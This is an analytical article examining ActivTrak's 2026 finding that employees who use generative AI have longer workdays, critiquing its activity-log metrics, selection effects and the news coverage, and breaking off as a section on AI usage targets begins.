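# AI usage as an employer target, and the response to ActivTrak's finding of longer workdays

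## ActivTrak's report and the remark about AI usage

ActivTrak, a company in Austin, Texas, sells software that employers use to monitor and analyse what their staff do on work computers. On 29 October 2026 it released an analysis of working days and generative AI, meaning tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot that produce text, code or images on request. Its main finding was that employees who use AI have workdays up to 90 minutes longer than those who do not. Gabriela Mauch, the executive who presented it, advised managers that the goal "can't simply be AI usage". She was addressing employers who treat the amount of AI their staff use as a sign of success in itself. How far the finding supports her advice depends a good deal on what ActivTrak counts and how it defines words like "workday" and "productive".

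### The company and its activity logs

ActivTrak says it has more than 9,500 customer organisations. Its backers are the investment firms Sapphire Ventures and Elsewhere Partners, according to a profile by the event organiser Foundry. The product uses a small program, called an "agent", on each employee's computer. ActivTrak says the agent records which applications and websites a person uses, when they are typing or clicking, when they are only viewing, and when they step away. The agent encrypts this log and sends it to the company's servers, where software matches the same person across devices, removes duplicates and sorts the activity into categories. ActivTrak can also link to the employee's calendar to add meetings away from the screen. According to TechIntelPro, a trade site that summarised an analysts' report on the product, ActivTrak does not log keystrokes or access the camera.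 The log should therefore show that somebody typed in a word processor for forty minutes, but not what they typed.

After two minutes with no input, the software switches from "active" to "passive" time, on the assumption that the person is reading or listening. After five minutes with no input, it switches to "inactive" time, which doesn't count towards any of the productivity figures. Customers can change both limits. By default, the software logs a fifteen-minute coffee break as two active minutes, three passive ones and ten inactive ones. If someone spent ten minutes thinking with a pen and paper, it would log the last five as inactive.

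ActivTrak publishes its research under the name of its Productivity Lab. ActivTrak (2020) announced the Lab on 27 October 2020 and appointed Mauch, who had worked at McDonald's, McKinsey and KPMG, to lead it. The Lab draws mainly on the logs of ActivTrak's own customers and turns them into reports, benchmarks, tool kits and training. For its 2026 state of the workplace report, ActivTrak used more than 443 million hours of activity from 163,638 employees at 1,111 organisations over three years. Logs have an advantage over surveys because nobody has to remember or estimate how long they worked, but they contain only what a computer can register.

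### From press release to headline

ActivTrak (2026) published its October release on a Thursday, covering 9,140 employees at 467 companies. A Bloomberg newsletter picked it up on Monday 2 November. *AI Users Are Working Up to 90 Minutes Longer Every Day* (Gil, 2026) reported it the next day on the technology site Gizmodo. On 4 November, the technology site TechRadar published *'The goal can’t simply be AI usage'* (Moore, 2026), which used Mauch's remark as its headline and put her words before the 90-minute figure. Other outlets followed over the next ten days and gave varying accounts of why the workdays might be longer.

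TechRadar's headline includes only the first half of Mauch's remark. *AI use lengthens workdays by up to 90 minutes, study* (Sugue, 2026), in the trade publication IT Brief, includes both halves. "For leaders, the goal can't simply be AI usage," Mauch said; they should treat it as "a means to measurable gains in productivity, efficiency and business performance".

The second half of Mauch's sentence changes its meaning. On its own, the first half could be taken as a warning against AI, or at least against pushing it on staff. The full sentence is a demand that AI produce a benefit and that someone check that it does. In ordinary economic usage, productivity is output for a given input, most often per hour of work. Efficiency is a similar idea and usually means getting the same result with less time, money or effort. Business performance is broader and covers revenue, profit and customer retention.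 A company could meet Mauch's condition with very heavy AI use or very little if it could show one of these gains, but a usage figure alone, such as 90% of staff having logged in to a chatbot, would not be enough.

### Usage metrics, usage targets and outcome metrics

Imagine a furniture shop gives the team that answers customers' emails an AI assistant that drafts replies. The manager can see that one employee, Ana, opened the assistant twelve times on Tuesday. That count is an AI usage metric, as are minutes in the tool, prompts and logins. An AI usage target is a level of use that the employer requires, rewards or ranks people by. The count becomes a target if the manager tells everybody to open the assistant at least ten times a day, or posts a ranking of who used it most. An outcome metric would be something like the number of customers' problems Ana solves per paid hour, or the share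 of customers who have to write in again about the same problem.

The number is twelve in both cases, but Ana's reason for producing it changes. When the manager only watches, Ana opens the assistant when she expects it to help. With a target, she has a reason to open it even for replies she could write faster on her own, and on a slow day she can reach ten by asking it to reword emails that were already fine. The usage metric goes up, but dealing with the broken chairs takes as long as before. A modest target might still help a team that has never tried the assistant, since the team may need a push to find out where it is useful.

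ActivTrak's categories are based on AI usage. In the October analysis, a "heavy" user is someone who spends more than 45 minutes a day in AI tools over at least five sessions. An employer who told staff to become heavy users would turn the category into a target, though ActivTrak did not propose that.

### What counts as a workday, and as productive

The 90 minutes refer to the workday span. ActivTrak's *Glossary* for its AI reports defines this as the average time between a person's first and last recorded activity of the day. The span includes lunch and any other time away from work between those two points. A parent who works from nine to three, collects the children, and works again from eight to nine in the evening has worked seven hours but has a span of twelve.

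So a longer span can mean more work, or the same work with more gaps in it. Some of the coverage missed this point. In *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, Wilkins (2026) wrote in Futurism of an average "active workday", which suggests that people were at their keyboards throughout. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) says that the figures are spans and not necessarily hours of uninterrupted work.

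"Productive time" is the more misleading of the two terms. ActivTrak's *Glossary* of time measurement defines it as time in applications and websites that the customer's account classifies as work-related, whether the person is typing or only looking. Administrators can classify each application as productive, unproductive or undefined. ActivTrak also classifies many of them automatically, using crowdsourced information, and lets a company set different rules for different groups, so Facebook can count as productive for marketing and unproductive for everyone else.

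The count of productive hours does not take output into account. An analyst who spends six hours on a spreadsheet that her manager throws away has six productive hours, while a colleague who builds a better one in two hours and then stops working has only two.

ActivTrak counts an AI tool as "approved" when the customer has put it in the AI category and classified it as productive. All time spent in an approved chatbot then counts as productive, including time spent correcting its mistakes, while the same task in an unapproved chatbot counts as unproductive. A rise in productive time among people who use approved AI tools is therefore poor evidence that the tools make them productive in the ordinary sense.

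The difficulty carries over into the reports that ActivTrak sells on the effects of AI. These sort employees into four stages of "AI adoption maturity" according to how often they use AI, for what share of their productive time, and in how many sessions a day. Stage 0 is no use at all. Someone reaches Stage 3, for instance, by using AI every workday, for more than 10% of productive time and in more than five sessions a day. (The stages are separate from the heavy, regular and light groups of the October analysis.) The report then takes each higher stage and subtracts the Stage 0 figure from it:

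Δ metric = value at Stage 1, 2 or 3 − value at Stage 0

ActivTrak subtracts the Stage 0 score from the Stage 2 score on four metrics. For example, if people at Stage 0 score 42% on a metric and people at Stage 2 score 51%, the report shows a rise of nine percentage points.

| Metric | How ActivTrak calculates it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall utilisation | Average productive hours per day, divided by the goal for productive hours | 7.35 hours against a goal of 7 is 105% |
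| Workday span | Hours from first to last recorded activity | 9:00 to 17:15 is 8.25 hours |
| Focused time | Share of productive time in uninterrupted work | 4.2 of 7 hours is 60% |
| Core activity efficiency | Share of productive time in applications that the company has marked as most important | 4.2 of 7 hours is 60% |

All four figures measure time. Even "efficiency" here is a share of hours and does not compare results with effort. If a lawyer began drafting twice as many sound contracts in the same seven hours and the same applications, none of the four figures would have to change. If she drafted the same number as before but spent 21 more minutes a day in those applications, her utilisation would rise from 100% to 105%. This measure therefore counts a longer day with no extra output as an improvement, which is close to the opposite of what Mauch asked leaders to look for. The subtraction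 also compares different people, rather than the same people before and after they took up AI, although the report presents the result as a change.

ActivTrak has blurred the distinction between time and output before. A release from its Lab, published by HRTech Cube as *60% of Workers Underperform, Costing $11.2M per 1,000 Staff*, announced that employers were getting only 87% of expected output while paying full salaries. The release compared digital activity logs from May 2025 with a daily productivity goal, which in ActivTrak's system is a number of hours. The missing 13% was apparently time in work applications, and activity logs alone could not show whether any work went undone.

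### ActivTrak's commercial interest

ActivTrak sells tools to measure both things Mauch's sentence covers, AI usage and the gains from it. Its product list includes "AI Usage Measurement" and "AI Productivity Impact", along with AI benchmarking, management of AI spending and employee activity monitoring. The AI reports are an add-on and require a second add-on, a data connection. ActivTrak says a newer product line, Workflow, will find where AI could help and measure the business impact. Employers who accept that usage is not enough and that gains have to be measurable have a reason to buy these products.

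Mauch is both ActivTrak's chief customer officer and head of the Lab. When the Lab's workplace report came out earlier in 2026, she said in an ActivTrak release that leaders now had to close "the AI measurement gap". In June the company began selling a benchmarking assessment under the Lab's name that compares a client's work patterns with those of its peers. BriefGlance's *Beyond the Metrics* (2026) dates the launch to 3 June.

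ActivTrak's interest in selling measurement tools does not make the 90-minute figure wrong. It is unclear which result would have suited the company best, since a finding that AI users go home early would have sold those tools about as well. The interest matters more for how the company framed the finding, with more metrics as the remedy for a doubtful one, and for what it chose to publish. The data are proprietary, and the company selected the comparisons in the release. The figure should be treated as a lead that independent research can follow up.

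ActivTrak also does not oppose usage targets as such. In August, its chief executive wrote in Fortune (2026) that leaders have a responsibility to define "maturity targets" for AI adoption, which are close to usage targets. The chief executive also warned that employees who take up AI mostly keep using it, so a leader who drives everyone to the deepest tier may lock them into a level of use "where productivity gains stall out and costs exceed benefits". The company's position seems to be that employers should choose a level of AI use with care and check the results, which is milder than TechRadar's headline suggests.

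### The argument that employers would have to answer

Together, the finding and the remark suggest that an employer who measures success by AI use will get longer workdays from its staff but no more work, a conclusion that goes further than either one alone.

For that to hold, AI use has to lengthen the day. The difference could instead come from selection, if people who already had too much to do were the ones who turned to AI. The extra time must also fail to produce a matching amount of extra work. A longer day in which much more gets done is a different problem, perhaps one of pay or health, and some employers would not see it as a problem at all. Finally, the target itself has to cause some of the harm. ActivTrak's data doesn't directly help with this, because ActivTrak compared people who use AI with people who don't, not companies with usage targets with companies without them. Even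 if AI did add 90 minutes to everyone's day, it would still be unclear whether requiring AI use is worse than letting people use it as they like.

Employers need to know how much of this argument is consistent with evidence from outside ActivTrak's logs and, if it holds, what they could measure instead of AI use.

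## Activity logs: what the report measured

ActivTrak's October analysis compares groups of employees over the same six months, which Tech Times UK gives as 1 April to 25 September 2026. All 9,140 were knowledge workers (people who mainly handle information, usually at a computer). ActivTrak grouped them by how long they spent in generative AI tools each day. Light users spent less than 10 minutes, regular users 10 to 45, and heavy users more than 45. The fourth group was non-users, and most of the published comparisons are with that group.

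The groups reflect decisions by employees or their employers about how much AI to use, so the figures show how the groups differed but not why. The summary line of ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026) is worded accordingly, offering findings on how AI usage "relates to" workday length. Mauch went further in her remarks to the press, making the causal claim that AI "contributes to longer workdays, more application switching and shorter focus sessions".

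The sample is small by ActivTrak's standards, at about 20 people per company. *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026), published a few months earlier, covered 120,620 people at 1,009 organisations, or about 120 per organisation. Neither Sugue nor Tech Times UK explains how ActivTrak picked the 9,140 people, or how many of them were heavy users. Heavy users may have been few, because an earlier ActivTrak analysis found that most employees who use AI spend less than 1% of their work hours in it, or under five minutes of an eight-hour day. Forty-five minutes would be about 9%. IT Brief reported, from ActivTrak data for 2023 to 2025, that only 3% of AI users spent between 7% and 10% of their hours in AI tools. If heavy users were still that rare in 2026, the October sample would contain fewer than 300 of them. Use has grown since then, so the true number may be a good deal higher.

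### The differences between the groups

| Measure | AI users | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Workday span | 8.4 to 9.1 hours (all AI users) | 7.6 hours (non-users) |
| After-hours work | 18 minutes a day more (heavy users) | Non-users |
| Share of the day outside scheduled hours | 32.3% (heavy users) | 31.9% (non-users) |
| Application switches per hour | 1.1 (heavy users) | 0.95 (non-users) |
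| Length of an uninterrupted focus session | 37.8 minutes (heavy users) | 48.2 minutes (light users) |
| Formal meetings as a share of work time | 3% (heavy users) | 5% (non-users) |

The 90 minutes in the headlines is the difference between 9.1 hours, the top of the range for AI users, and 7.6 hours. At the bottom of the range, the gap is 48 minutes. AI users' days were therefore 11% to 20% longer.

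Some of the other gaps look small when converted to daily figures. Heavy users switched applications about nine times in an 8.4-hour day, and non-users about seven times in 7.6 hours. Both groups switched about once an hour, far less often than most office workers move between their email and a document, so ActivTrak presumably leaves out quick glances at another window. If "work time" is close to the workday span, heavy users spent about 15 minutes a day in formal meetings and non-users about 23.

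The focus figures compare heavy AI users with light users, while most of the other rows use non-users as the comparison group. Heavy users' focus sessions were about ten minutes (22%) shorter than light users'. This difference is hard to interpret without the figure for non-users. Heavy users may concentrate for shorter stretches than non-users, or light users may have unusually long sessions.

### Who has the 90-minute gap?

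It would be natural to assume that the people who use AI most also have the longest days, and Wilkins credited the 90 minutes to heavy users. The coverage by Sugue and Tech Times UK gives only the range, with no span for each group. The after-hours figures allow a rough estimate, though. Heavy users did 18 minutes more after-hours work than non-users, yet it took up almost the same share of their day. That can only happen if their day was longer, and the two shares give an idea of how much longer:

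Non-users' after-hours time = 31.9% × 7.6 hours ≈ 145 minutes

Heavy users' after-hours time ≈ 145 + 18 = 163 minutes

Heavy users' workday span ≈ 163 ÷ 0.323 ≈ 505 minutes ≈ 8.4 hours

This puts heavy users at the bottom of the range for AI users, about 50 minutes above non-users. Because the published figures are rounded, heavy users' workday could be anywhere between 8.3 and 8.5 hours, but not 9.1. At 9.1 hours, they would have had about 176 minutes of after-hours work, and the gap with non-users would have been about 31 minutes instead of 18. Regular or light users therefore probably had the longest days.

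If the longer workdays belonged to light users, AI is an unlikely cause, because it is hard to see how less than ten minutes a day in a chatbot could add an hour and a half to the day. AI is a more plausible cause for regular users, who might draft a proposal with it in twenty minutes and then spend the rest of the afternoon on a project they would not otherwise have taken on. But heavy users should then show at least as much of this effect, and on this estimate they show less.

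The estimate assumes that the two percentages are shares of the workday span. Tech Times UK's description of them as proportions of the workday is consistent with that. But according to Sugue, ActivTrak's weekday measure of after-hours work counts only productive screen time outside scheduled hours, so ActivTrak may have divided by total productive time instead. (At weekends it counts any spell of less than two productive hours, because a longer one could be a regular shift.) In that case, if non-users averaged 6 hours 17 minutes of productive time, the figure Altemus gives for them in the larger sample, the same calculation would give heavy users about 50 more productive minutes than non-users. It would not give the length of heavy users' workday span, which could well be 9.1 hours. The estimate would also be off if ActivTrak calculated a percentage for each employee and then averaged them.

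The percentages also look odd. If the average non-user does 145 minutes of work outside scheduled hours in a 7.6-hour span, only about five hours are left inside the schedule, including breaks, which is low for a full-time job. This may be because the schedules in the software don't match the hours people work. An employee who works from seven to three but is scheduled for nine to five logs up to two hours of "after-hours" work every morning, then leaves at three. The extra 18 minutes therefore may not be evening work. ActivTrak could clear up most of this by publishing the span for each group and the formula for the shares.

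### Switching between tools, or between jobs

ActivTrak also compared AI tools built into software people already use with AI tools they open in a browser. Employees with built-in AI averaged 0.6 application switches an hour, and those with browser-based AI averaged between 1.7 and 4.2. ActivTrak calls this a possible "swivel-chair tax", after the office worker who keeps turning from one screen to another. If Ana at the furniture shop has to copy a customer's email into a chatbot, wait for a draft and paste it back, she switches applications twice for every reply. With an AI button inside her email program, she wouldn't have to switch.

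The explanation is sensible as far as it goes, but it complicates the claim that AI use fragments the day. Employees with built-in AI switched less often than people who used no AI (0.6 times an hour against 0.95), so any extra switching among AI users must come from the browser-based group. ActivTrak reported that this group switched more than four times as often as non-users. That is true at the top of the group's range, but the bottom, 1.7 switches an hour, is a little under twice the non-users' rate.

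The differences between the tools may reflect differences between the jobs of the people using them. Sugue reports that software engineers were more likely to have built-in AI and averaged 0.6 switches an hour, the same as the overall figure for built-in AI. They spent 78.5% of their active time in their core coding applications. Operations managers relied more on browser-based AI and averaged 1.1 switches an hour, rising to 4.1 in periods of heavy coordination. They spent 75.5% of their active time in core applications.

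An engineer may work in one program for most of the morning. An operations manager has to deal with suppliers, schedules, messages and spreadsheets, and would switch often with any kind of AI or none. The jump from 1.1 to 4.1 suggests this, since the amount of coordination apparently changed and the tool did not. To find the effect of the tool, ActivTrak would have to compare engineers who have built-in AI with engineers who use a browser, and do the same for managers. The managers also switched nearly twice as often as the engineers, but their share of time in core applications was only three percentage points lower, so any effect of switching on that share is small.

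### Selection

The problem with the engineers and managers is selection, which means that two groups already differed before the thing being studied could have any effect. Selection is a bigger problem for the workday spans. Gil mentions busy people turning to AI, but selection would also arise if AI use were associated with some other feature of the job that affects the span.

Part-time work is a simple case. Suppose that full-time staff have a span of 8.6 hours whether or not they use AI, that part-time staff have a span of 4.6 hours, and that none of the part-time staff use AI. If a quarter of the non-users are part-time, the average for non-users is:

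0.75 × 8.6 + 0.25 × 4.6 = 7.6 hours

Suppose AI users all work full-time and average 8.6 hours a day, compared with 7.6 for the other group. The one-hour gap would be well inside the range ActivTrak reported, even though AI had not lengthened anyone's workday. Only the 7.6 is a real figure in this example, and the October sample may contain few part-time staff. But Sugue's account mentions no adjustment for contracted hours, role or seniority.

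Role matters because AI use varies widely across occupations. Gallup found that 49% of US workers never used AI in their role in the last quarter of 2025, and that use was most common in knowledge-based work. ActivTrak removed the most obvious differences by including only knowledge workers. But payroll clerks and management consultants are both knowledge workers, and the consultants probably work longer days and have more use for a chatbot. Seniority could have a similar effect if managers work later and receive paid AI licences first.

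The employer can also be a source of selection. Some of the 467 companies may have both a culture of long hours and enthusiasm for AI, as a young software firm might, while others have neither. With about 20 employees per company, spread over four groups, each firm would have few colleagues to compare.

The group definitions also make people with longer workdays more likely to count as heavy users. ActivTrak sets the thresholds in minutes of AI use per day, so somebody who is at the computer for nine hours has more chances to reach 45 minutes than somebody who is there for five, even if both use AI equally often per hour of work. The requirement of five sessions adds to this bias. A threshold based on the share of working time spent using AI would avoid most of the problem.

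Selection could also hide an effect. If AI appealed mostly to people who wanted to finish early, their days might already have been shorter, and a comparison with non-users would understate how much AI had lengthened them. The examples above would all make the comparison overstate AI's effect. They seem more likely in ordinary office work, but ActivTrak's published figures are not enough to estimate how much they matter. A fairer test would compare people with the same job, employer and contracted hours, or follow the same people before and after they started using AI.

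### The eight-minute gap of March 2025

ActivTrak had compared the working days of AI users and non-users 19 months earlier and found a much smaller difference. According to ActivTrak's *Employees Are More Productive, Working Shorter Days With Increased Efficiency* (2025), AI users' days were 8 minutes longer than non-users'. AI users also spent 17 more minutes a day collaborating, 8 more multitasking and 27 fewer on focused work. The data covered 218,900 employees at 777 companies between January 2022 and December 2024, a sample more than twenty times as large as the one in October 2026.

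Greater use of AI may not explain the rise from 8 minutes to somewhere between 48 and 90. In the 2025 report, employees spent an average of nearly 10 minutes a day in AI tools, about the upper limit for a light user in the October analysis. ActivTrak's 2026 workplace report found that time spent in AI tools had gone up eightfold. If that increase had lengthened the workday, the heaviest users should have the longest days, but the after-hours figures suggest that they don't.

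The gap between AI users and non-users seems to have opened mostly because non-users' days are short, rather than because AI users' days have become unusually long. In the 2025 report, the average workday for all employees, with or without AI, was 8 hours 44 minutes (about 8.7 hours). In October 2026, AI users' workdays were close to that average, at 8.4 to 9.1 hours, while non-users' were more than an hour below it, at 7.6 hours.

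Selection could explain a shorter average day among non-users. In the 2025 report, 58% of employees used AI tools, and the 42% who did not must have included many ordinary full-time office staff who hadn't started yet. By the 2026 workplace report, adoption had reached 80%. The remaining 20% are likely to be a less typical group, with more part-time staff, more people who are rarely at a computer, and more whose jobs have little use for AI. If the people with ordinary full days moved to the AI group, the non-users' average day would fall even though nobody's hours had changed.

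This reading has weaknesses. The two samples differ, and ActivTrak may not have measured the average workday of 2025 in exactly the same way as the span of 2026. The company also found in its 2026 workplace report that workdays had become shorter in general. Part of the non-users' short day could therefore be a real reduction that AI users did not share, and in that case AI might have kept the users' days long.

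ActivTrak's definition of an AI user also varies. *ActivTrak CEO* (Farris, 2026), the chief executive's article for Fortune, put AI users at 43% of the 120,620 employees in the mid-2026 data, only months after the workplace report had put adoption at 80%. One count may include anyone who ever opened an AI tool, while the other requires use within a given quarter. An occasional user could be classified differently in March 2025 and October 2026. If ActivTrak published spans for the same companies in both years, using one definition of an AI user, we could tell how much of the increase is real.

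### Shorter days in another ActivTrak analysis

In the mid-2026 data, heavier AI users also had shorter workdays, the opposite of the earlier finding. Employees at Stage 2 of ActivTrak's maturity scale, who use AI for routine tasks, had an average workday span of 7 hours 5 minutes, compared with 6 hours 46 minutes for those at Stage 3, who use it throughout their work. Altemus concluded that deep use of AI "drives shorter workdays" and that the fear of a treadmill of overwork was misplaced.

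The data cover October 2025 to June 2026, overlapping with the October analysis for three months. People at Stage 3 are also similar to heavy users, because the Stage 3 minimum of 10% of productive time is roughly 40 minutes a day. Yet their average span is lower than that of any group of AI users in the October analysis, by more than the whole 90-minute gap. Some of this difference must come from who is in the sample and how ActivTrak averages the days. For example, an average that includes Saturdays on which somebody logs in for twenty minutes will be lower than one for weekdays only.

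Altemus's causal claim is no better supported than Mauch's. The Stage 3 group was only 2% of the workforce (2,369 people), and its members may have had shorter days before they used AI. Both analyses compare different people at the same time, and they lead to opposite lessons for managers. Neither lesson deserves much weight until ActivTrak explains the difference.

### Hours and output

ActivTrak's location data include an example of long workdays with little work in them. According to Altemus's (2026) summary of the 2026 workplace report, people who split a day between home and the office had the longest workdays of any group but the least productive and focused time. If AI users split their days more often than non-users, the midday commute would explain part of the gap in workday length.

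In the mid-2026 data, AI users had 6 hours 34 minutes of productive time a day, 17 minutes more than non-users. If the difference was similar in the October sample, most of the extra 48 to 90 minutes would be breaks, errands, time away from the screen and applications that don't count as work. This is a guess, since the samples differ, but it would make the finding look less like overwork and more like a workday with more gaps. Such a day can still be tiring, particularly if the gaps are too short to use.

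Altemus called the 17 minutes an advantage in "overall productive output", but productive time does not measure output. ActivTrak did not measure output in the October analysis either, so the analysis cannot show whether AI users' longer workdays came with a gain in productivity.

If the full 90-minute difference is accurate and every minute of both spans was work, the AI user's day is about 20% longer than the non-user's. If the AI user gets 30% more done, output per hour is up by nearly 9% and the employer gains, though the employee might fairly ask for more pay. If the AI user gets only 10% more done, output per hour is down by about 8%. The logs would show the same spans, switching and focus sessions in both cases.

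## News coverage: how the longer days were explained

Reporters covering ActivTrak's release knew that two groups' workdays differed in length but had no measure of what either group got done. Most either offered their own explanation for the difference or took one from Mauch. Much of the coverage also treated three claims as one: that AI users have longer days, that AI causes the longer days, and that the extra time yields nothing. Each claim needs its own evidence, and an employer could accept the first while rejecting the other two.

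### From "have" to "lengthens"

In the title of its release, ActivTrak wrote only that AI users "have" longer workdays. A causal version appeared within days. The web address of Bloomberg's 2 November newsletter item, which Gil links to, includes the words "AI is making employees work longer days". Gil's headline on Gizmodo makes no causal claim, but it has AI users "working" up to 90 minutes longer, which treats the whole workday as work, including the lunch break. Moore's headline on TechRadar does the same and adds the word "extra", which could mean more than other people work or more than the same people would have worked without AI. The line under the headline is "Is AI really saving you time at work?" A comparison of workdays can't answer that question, because someone who saves an hour with AI and spends it on another project has saved time but still goes home no earlier.

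*Egy tanulmány szerint több időt tölt munkával, aki rendszeresen AI-t használ*, in Hungary's PCWPlus, states outright in its standfirst that AI lengthens workdays instead of shortening them. Sugue's headline in IT Brief also uses "lengthens", but below it Sugue was more cautious, writing that workers who use AI "can have" longer days.

| Source | Are AI users' days longer? | Does AI cause it? | Does the extra time yield anything? |
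|---|---|---|---|
| ActivTrak (title of the release) | Yes | No claim | No claim |
| Mauch | Yes | AI "contributes to" it | AI "may" speed up tasks |
| Gil | Yes, as time worked | Possibly | Left open |
| Moore (headline and standfirst) | Yes, as time worked | No claim | Asks whether AI saves time |
| PCWPlus (headline and standfirst) | Yes, as time worked | Yes | No claim |
| Tech Times UK | Yes, as spans | Not established | Left open |
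| Wilkins | Yes, as active time | Yes, by implication | No, workers are "becoming less efficient" |
| Sugue | Yes, as spans | Yes in the headline | Switching and late work can cancel gains |

Tech Times UK gave the most careful account. Its headline also describes people as "working" longer, but the article states that the analysis does not establish a cause. It attributes heavy users' 18 additional minutes of after-hours work mostly to their longer day overall. Wilkins described the same minutes as "extra billable time" that heavy users are "having to spend", but activity logs don't show whether anyone billed for the time or had to work it.

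Wilkins also attributed the whole range of 8.4 to 9.1 hours to heavy users. This made the causal claim look stronger than it is, as if people worked longer the more AI they used, though the after-hours figures suggest otherwise.

### Mauch's "contributes to"

Mauch's account carries more weight than any reporter's because she runs the Lab that did the analysis. Gil, Wilkins and Sugue all quote her full sentence, in which she grants that AI "may help employees complete tasks faster" but says "our research shows" that it contributes to longer workdays. She hedged the benefit but not the harm, though ActivTrak's comparison can't establish either.

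"Contributes to" is a weaker claim than "lengthens" because it allows for other causes, including selection. Her wording still implies that AI users' days would be at least a little shorter without AI, but the data show only that AI use and longer workdays are correlated.

The company has also changed its position on the direction. In March 2025, ActivTrak (2025) introduced its eight-minute difference by saying that AI usage "doesn't lead to shorter work days". Altemus concluded the opposite the following year.

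Trends in ActivTrak's own data are also hard to reconcile with a large effect. Between its 2025 and 2026 workplace reports, the share of employees using AI rose from 58% to 80%. If taking up AI added 48 to 90 minutes to a person's day, that increase would have raised the average workday by 11 to 20 minutes. In its March 2026 release, ActivTrak reported that the average workday had instead fallen by 2%, or about ten minutes. The share of "overutilized" employees, presumably those far above their goal for productive hours, fell from 12% to 7%. Productive time on Saturdays, however, rose 46% to an average of 4 hours 37 minutes. Something unrelated to AI may have shortened weekdays over the same period and hidden an effect, but it would have had to be fairly large.

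Mauch said in the March release that AI was "increasing the speed and density of how work happens". A denser day has more work in each hour. But AI users' extra time may be mostly gaps, judging by the productive-time figures from mid-2026. If so, their days are less dense than other people's, and "longer" and "denser" may not describe the same effect.

ActivTrak could run a better test by tracking workers' hours as their use of AI changes. It appears to have the data, since a footnote to the March release describes a comparison of the same users over the 180 days before and after they adopted AI. ActivTrak's *Only 2% of Workforce Has Reached the Stage Where AI Transforms Workflows* (2026) also reports that over 82% of AI users kept up their use from one quarter to the next. If these users' days didn't get longer relative to those of similar colleagues, the phrase "contributes to" would be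 hard to defend.

### Rival explanations and how to tell them apart

Gil offered three explanations without choosing between them. People who already worked long hours may be more likely to adopt AI, AI may encourage people to take on more work, or sorting through poor AI output may take up time. They can all be partly true at once. Leaving breaks aside, the difference between AI users and non-users is:

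Gap = difference before AI + time on added work + time checking and correcting − time saved

Suppose the gap is 60 minutes. All of it could have existed before anyone used AI. It could also come from 100 minutes of added work and 20 minutes of checking, minus 60 minutes saved. Or it could come from 90 minutes of checking minus 30 minutes saved, with no added work. The workday span would be the same in all three cases, but an employer would want to respond differently to each.

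Data on the same people's hours before they adopted AI would largely settle whether selection is responsible. Suppose a group's average span was 8.5 hours before it adopted AI and 8.7 hours afterwards, while colleagues in similar jobs who never used AI stayed at 7.6. The gap is now 1.1 hours, but 0.9 hours of it existed before the group adopted AI, so the best estimate of AI's effect would be 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. Even this estimate could be too high if people start using AI in the week they take on a large project, because their hours would have risen anyway. Employers could avoid this problem by studying staff who all received an AI tool on a date unrelated to their workload.

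Mauch's explanation to Bloomberg was closest to the idea that people take on more work. In a productivity-driven economy, she said, "if we get some, we want more". Economists call something similar a rebound effect, in which people use more of a thing when it becomes cheaper, sometimes so much more that total spending rises. In this case, each task takes less time, and people take on so many more tasks that their total working time rises. If AI cut the time per task by 20%, people would have to do over 25% more tasks before their days got longer, and roughly 38% to 50% more to make their days 11% to 20% longer. An increase of that size should be visible in a company's records of finished reports, closed support requests or completed projects, so this explanation is one of the easier ones to check.

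Mauch's "we" leaves it unclear who wants more. Wilkins suggested that employers use AI as an excuse to demand more labour, whether or not it makes anyone more efficient. Employees may also lengthen their own days. The Berkeley researchers whose study Gil and Tech Times UK cite found people extending their hours "often without being asked to do so", as Counts reports in an interview for the university. Comparing job assignments and quotas from before and after an AI rollout would help distinguish the two explanations. If managers raised quotas and hours then increased, that would support Wilkins's view. If quotas stayed the same and employees started extra projects of their own, a manager who wanted shorter days would have to discourage some of those projects.

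Checking AI output is harder to see in activity logs, because correcting a chatbot's draft and writing one from scratch both appear as time in a word processor. Saved versions of the documents would help, as would asking a sample of staff to note how long they spend on corrections. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, reported in *Companies Are Leaving AI Gains on the Table* (2026) that employees spent nearly 40% of the time AI saved them fixing low-quality output. That wastes much of the time saved but doesn't lengthen the day. If Ana at the furniture shop saves 60 minutes on her replies and spends 24 of them fixing bad drafts, she still saves 36 minutes. Checking could explain longer days only where it takes more time than AI saves, which may well happen in some jobs but can't be typical if Workday's figure is about right.

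Sugue also suggested that moving between systems may cancel out the gains. This doesn't explain the gap for heavy users as a group, because they made only about two more application switches a day than non-users. Each switch would have to add at least 24 minutes to lengthen the day by 48 minutes. The explanation is more plausible for people who use AI in a browser. At the top of their range, 4.2 switches an hour, they would make about 31 more switches in a 9.1-hour day than non-users make in their own workday, and three minutes lost to each would account for the full 90 minutes. If ActivTrak published workday spans for built-in and browser-based AI within the same occupation, readers could see whether browser users do have longer days.

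Sugue also wrote that AI might simply redistribute effort across the working day, which would lengthen the span without adding much work.

### Whether the extra time is wasted

These explanations have different implications for output. If selection explains the longer days, they don't show whether AI helps. If people take on more work, they are getting more done, possibly much more, and the concern is pay and exhaustion. If they spend the whole of the longer day on the same number of tasks, output per hour falls by about 10% to 16%. Checking and switching could cause this. So the argument that employers will get longer days without more work depends on explanations for which ActivTrak's release offers little direct evidence.

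Gil began the Gizmodo article with predictions by Bill Gates and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI could bring shorter working weeks. Longer days among AI users are a poor test of those predictions, because the time AI saves may not necessarily go to the person who saves it. Gil also quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a 32-hour week with no loss of pay so that working families share in the gains. His position is consistent with AI saving time without shortening employees' hours.

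Wilkins made the strongest claim, writing that workers whom employers have forced to adopt AI are "becoming less efficient as time goes on". ActivTrak's October figures don't support this. Detecting a fall in efficiency requires data on output, which ActivTrak didn't measure. Showing a decline over time also requires figures from at least two dates, but the published comparisons treat the six months as one period. The suggestion that employers demand more labour doesn't imply inefficiency either, since output may rise in proportion to hours.

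The word "forced" is most relevant to usage targets. Testing that claim would require comparing employees who chose to use AI with employees whose managers required it, but ActivTrak's usage groups mix the two.

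## Incentive theory and company practice: what happens when AI use is the target

ActivTrak did not record which of the 467 employers in its October analysis had AI usage targets, so evidence on targets has to come from elsewhere. Economists have long studied what happens when employers reward work that is easy to count. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines a company that threatened to fine staff for using AI too little. Reporters have also covered internal AI rankings at Meta and Amazon.

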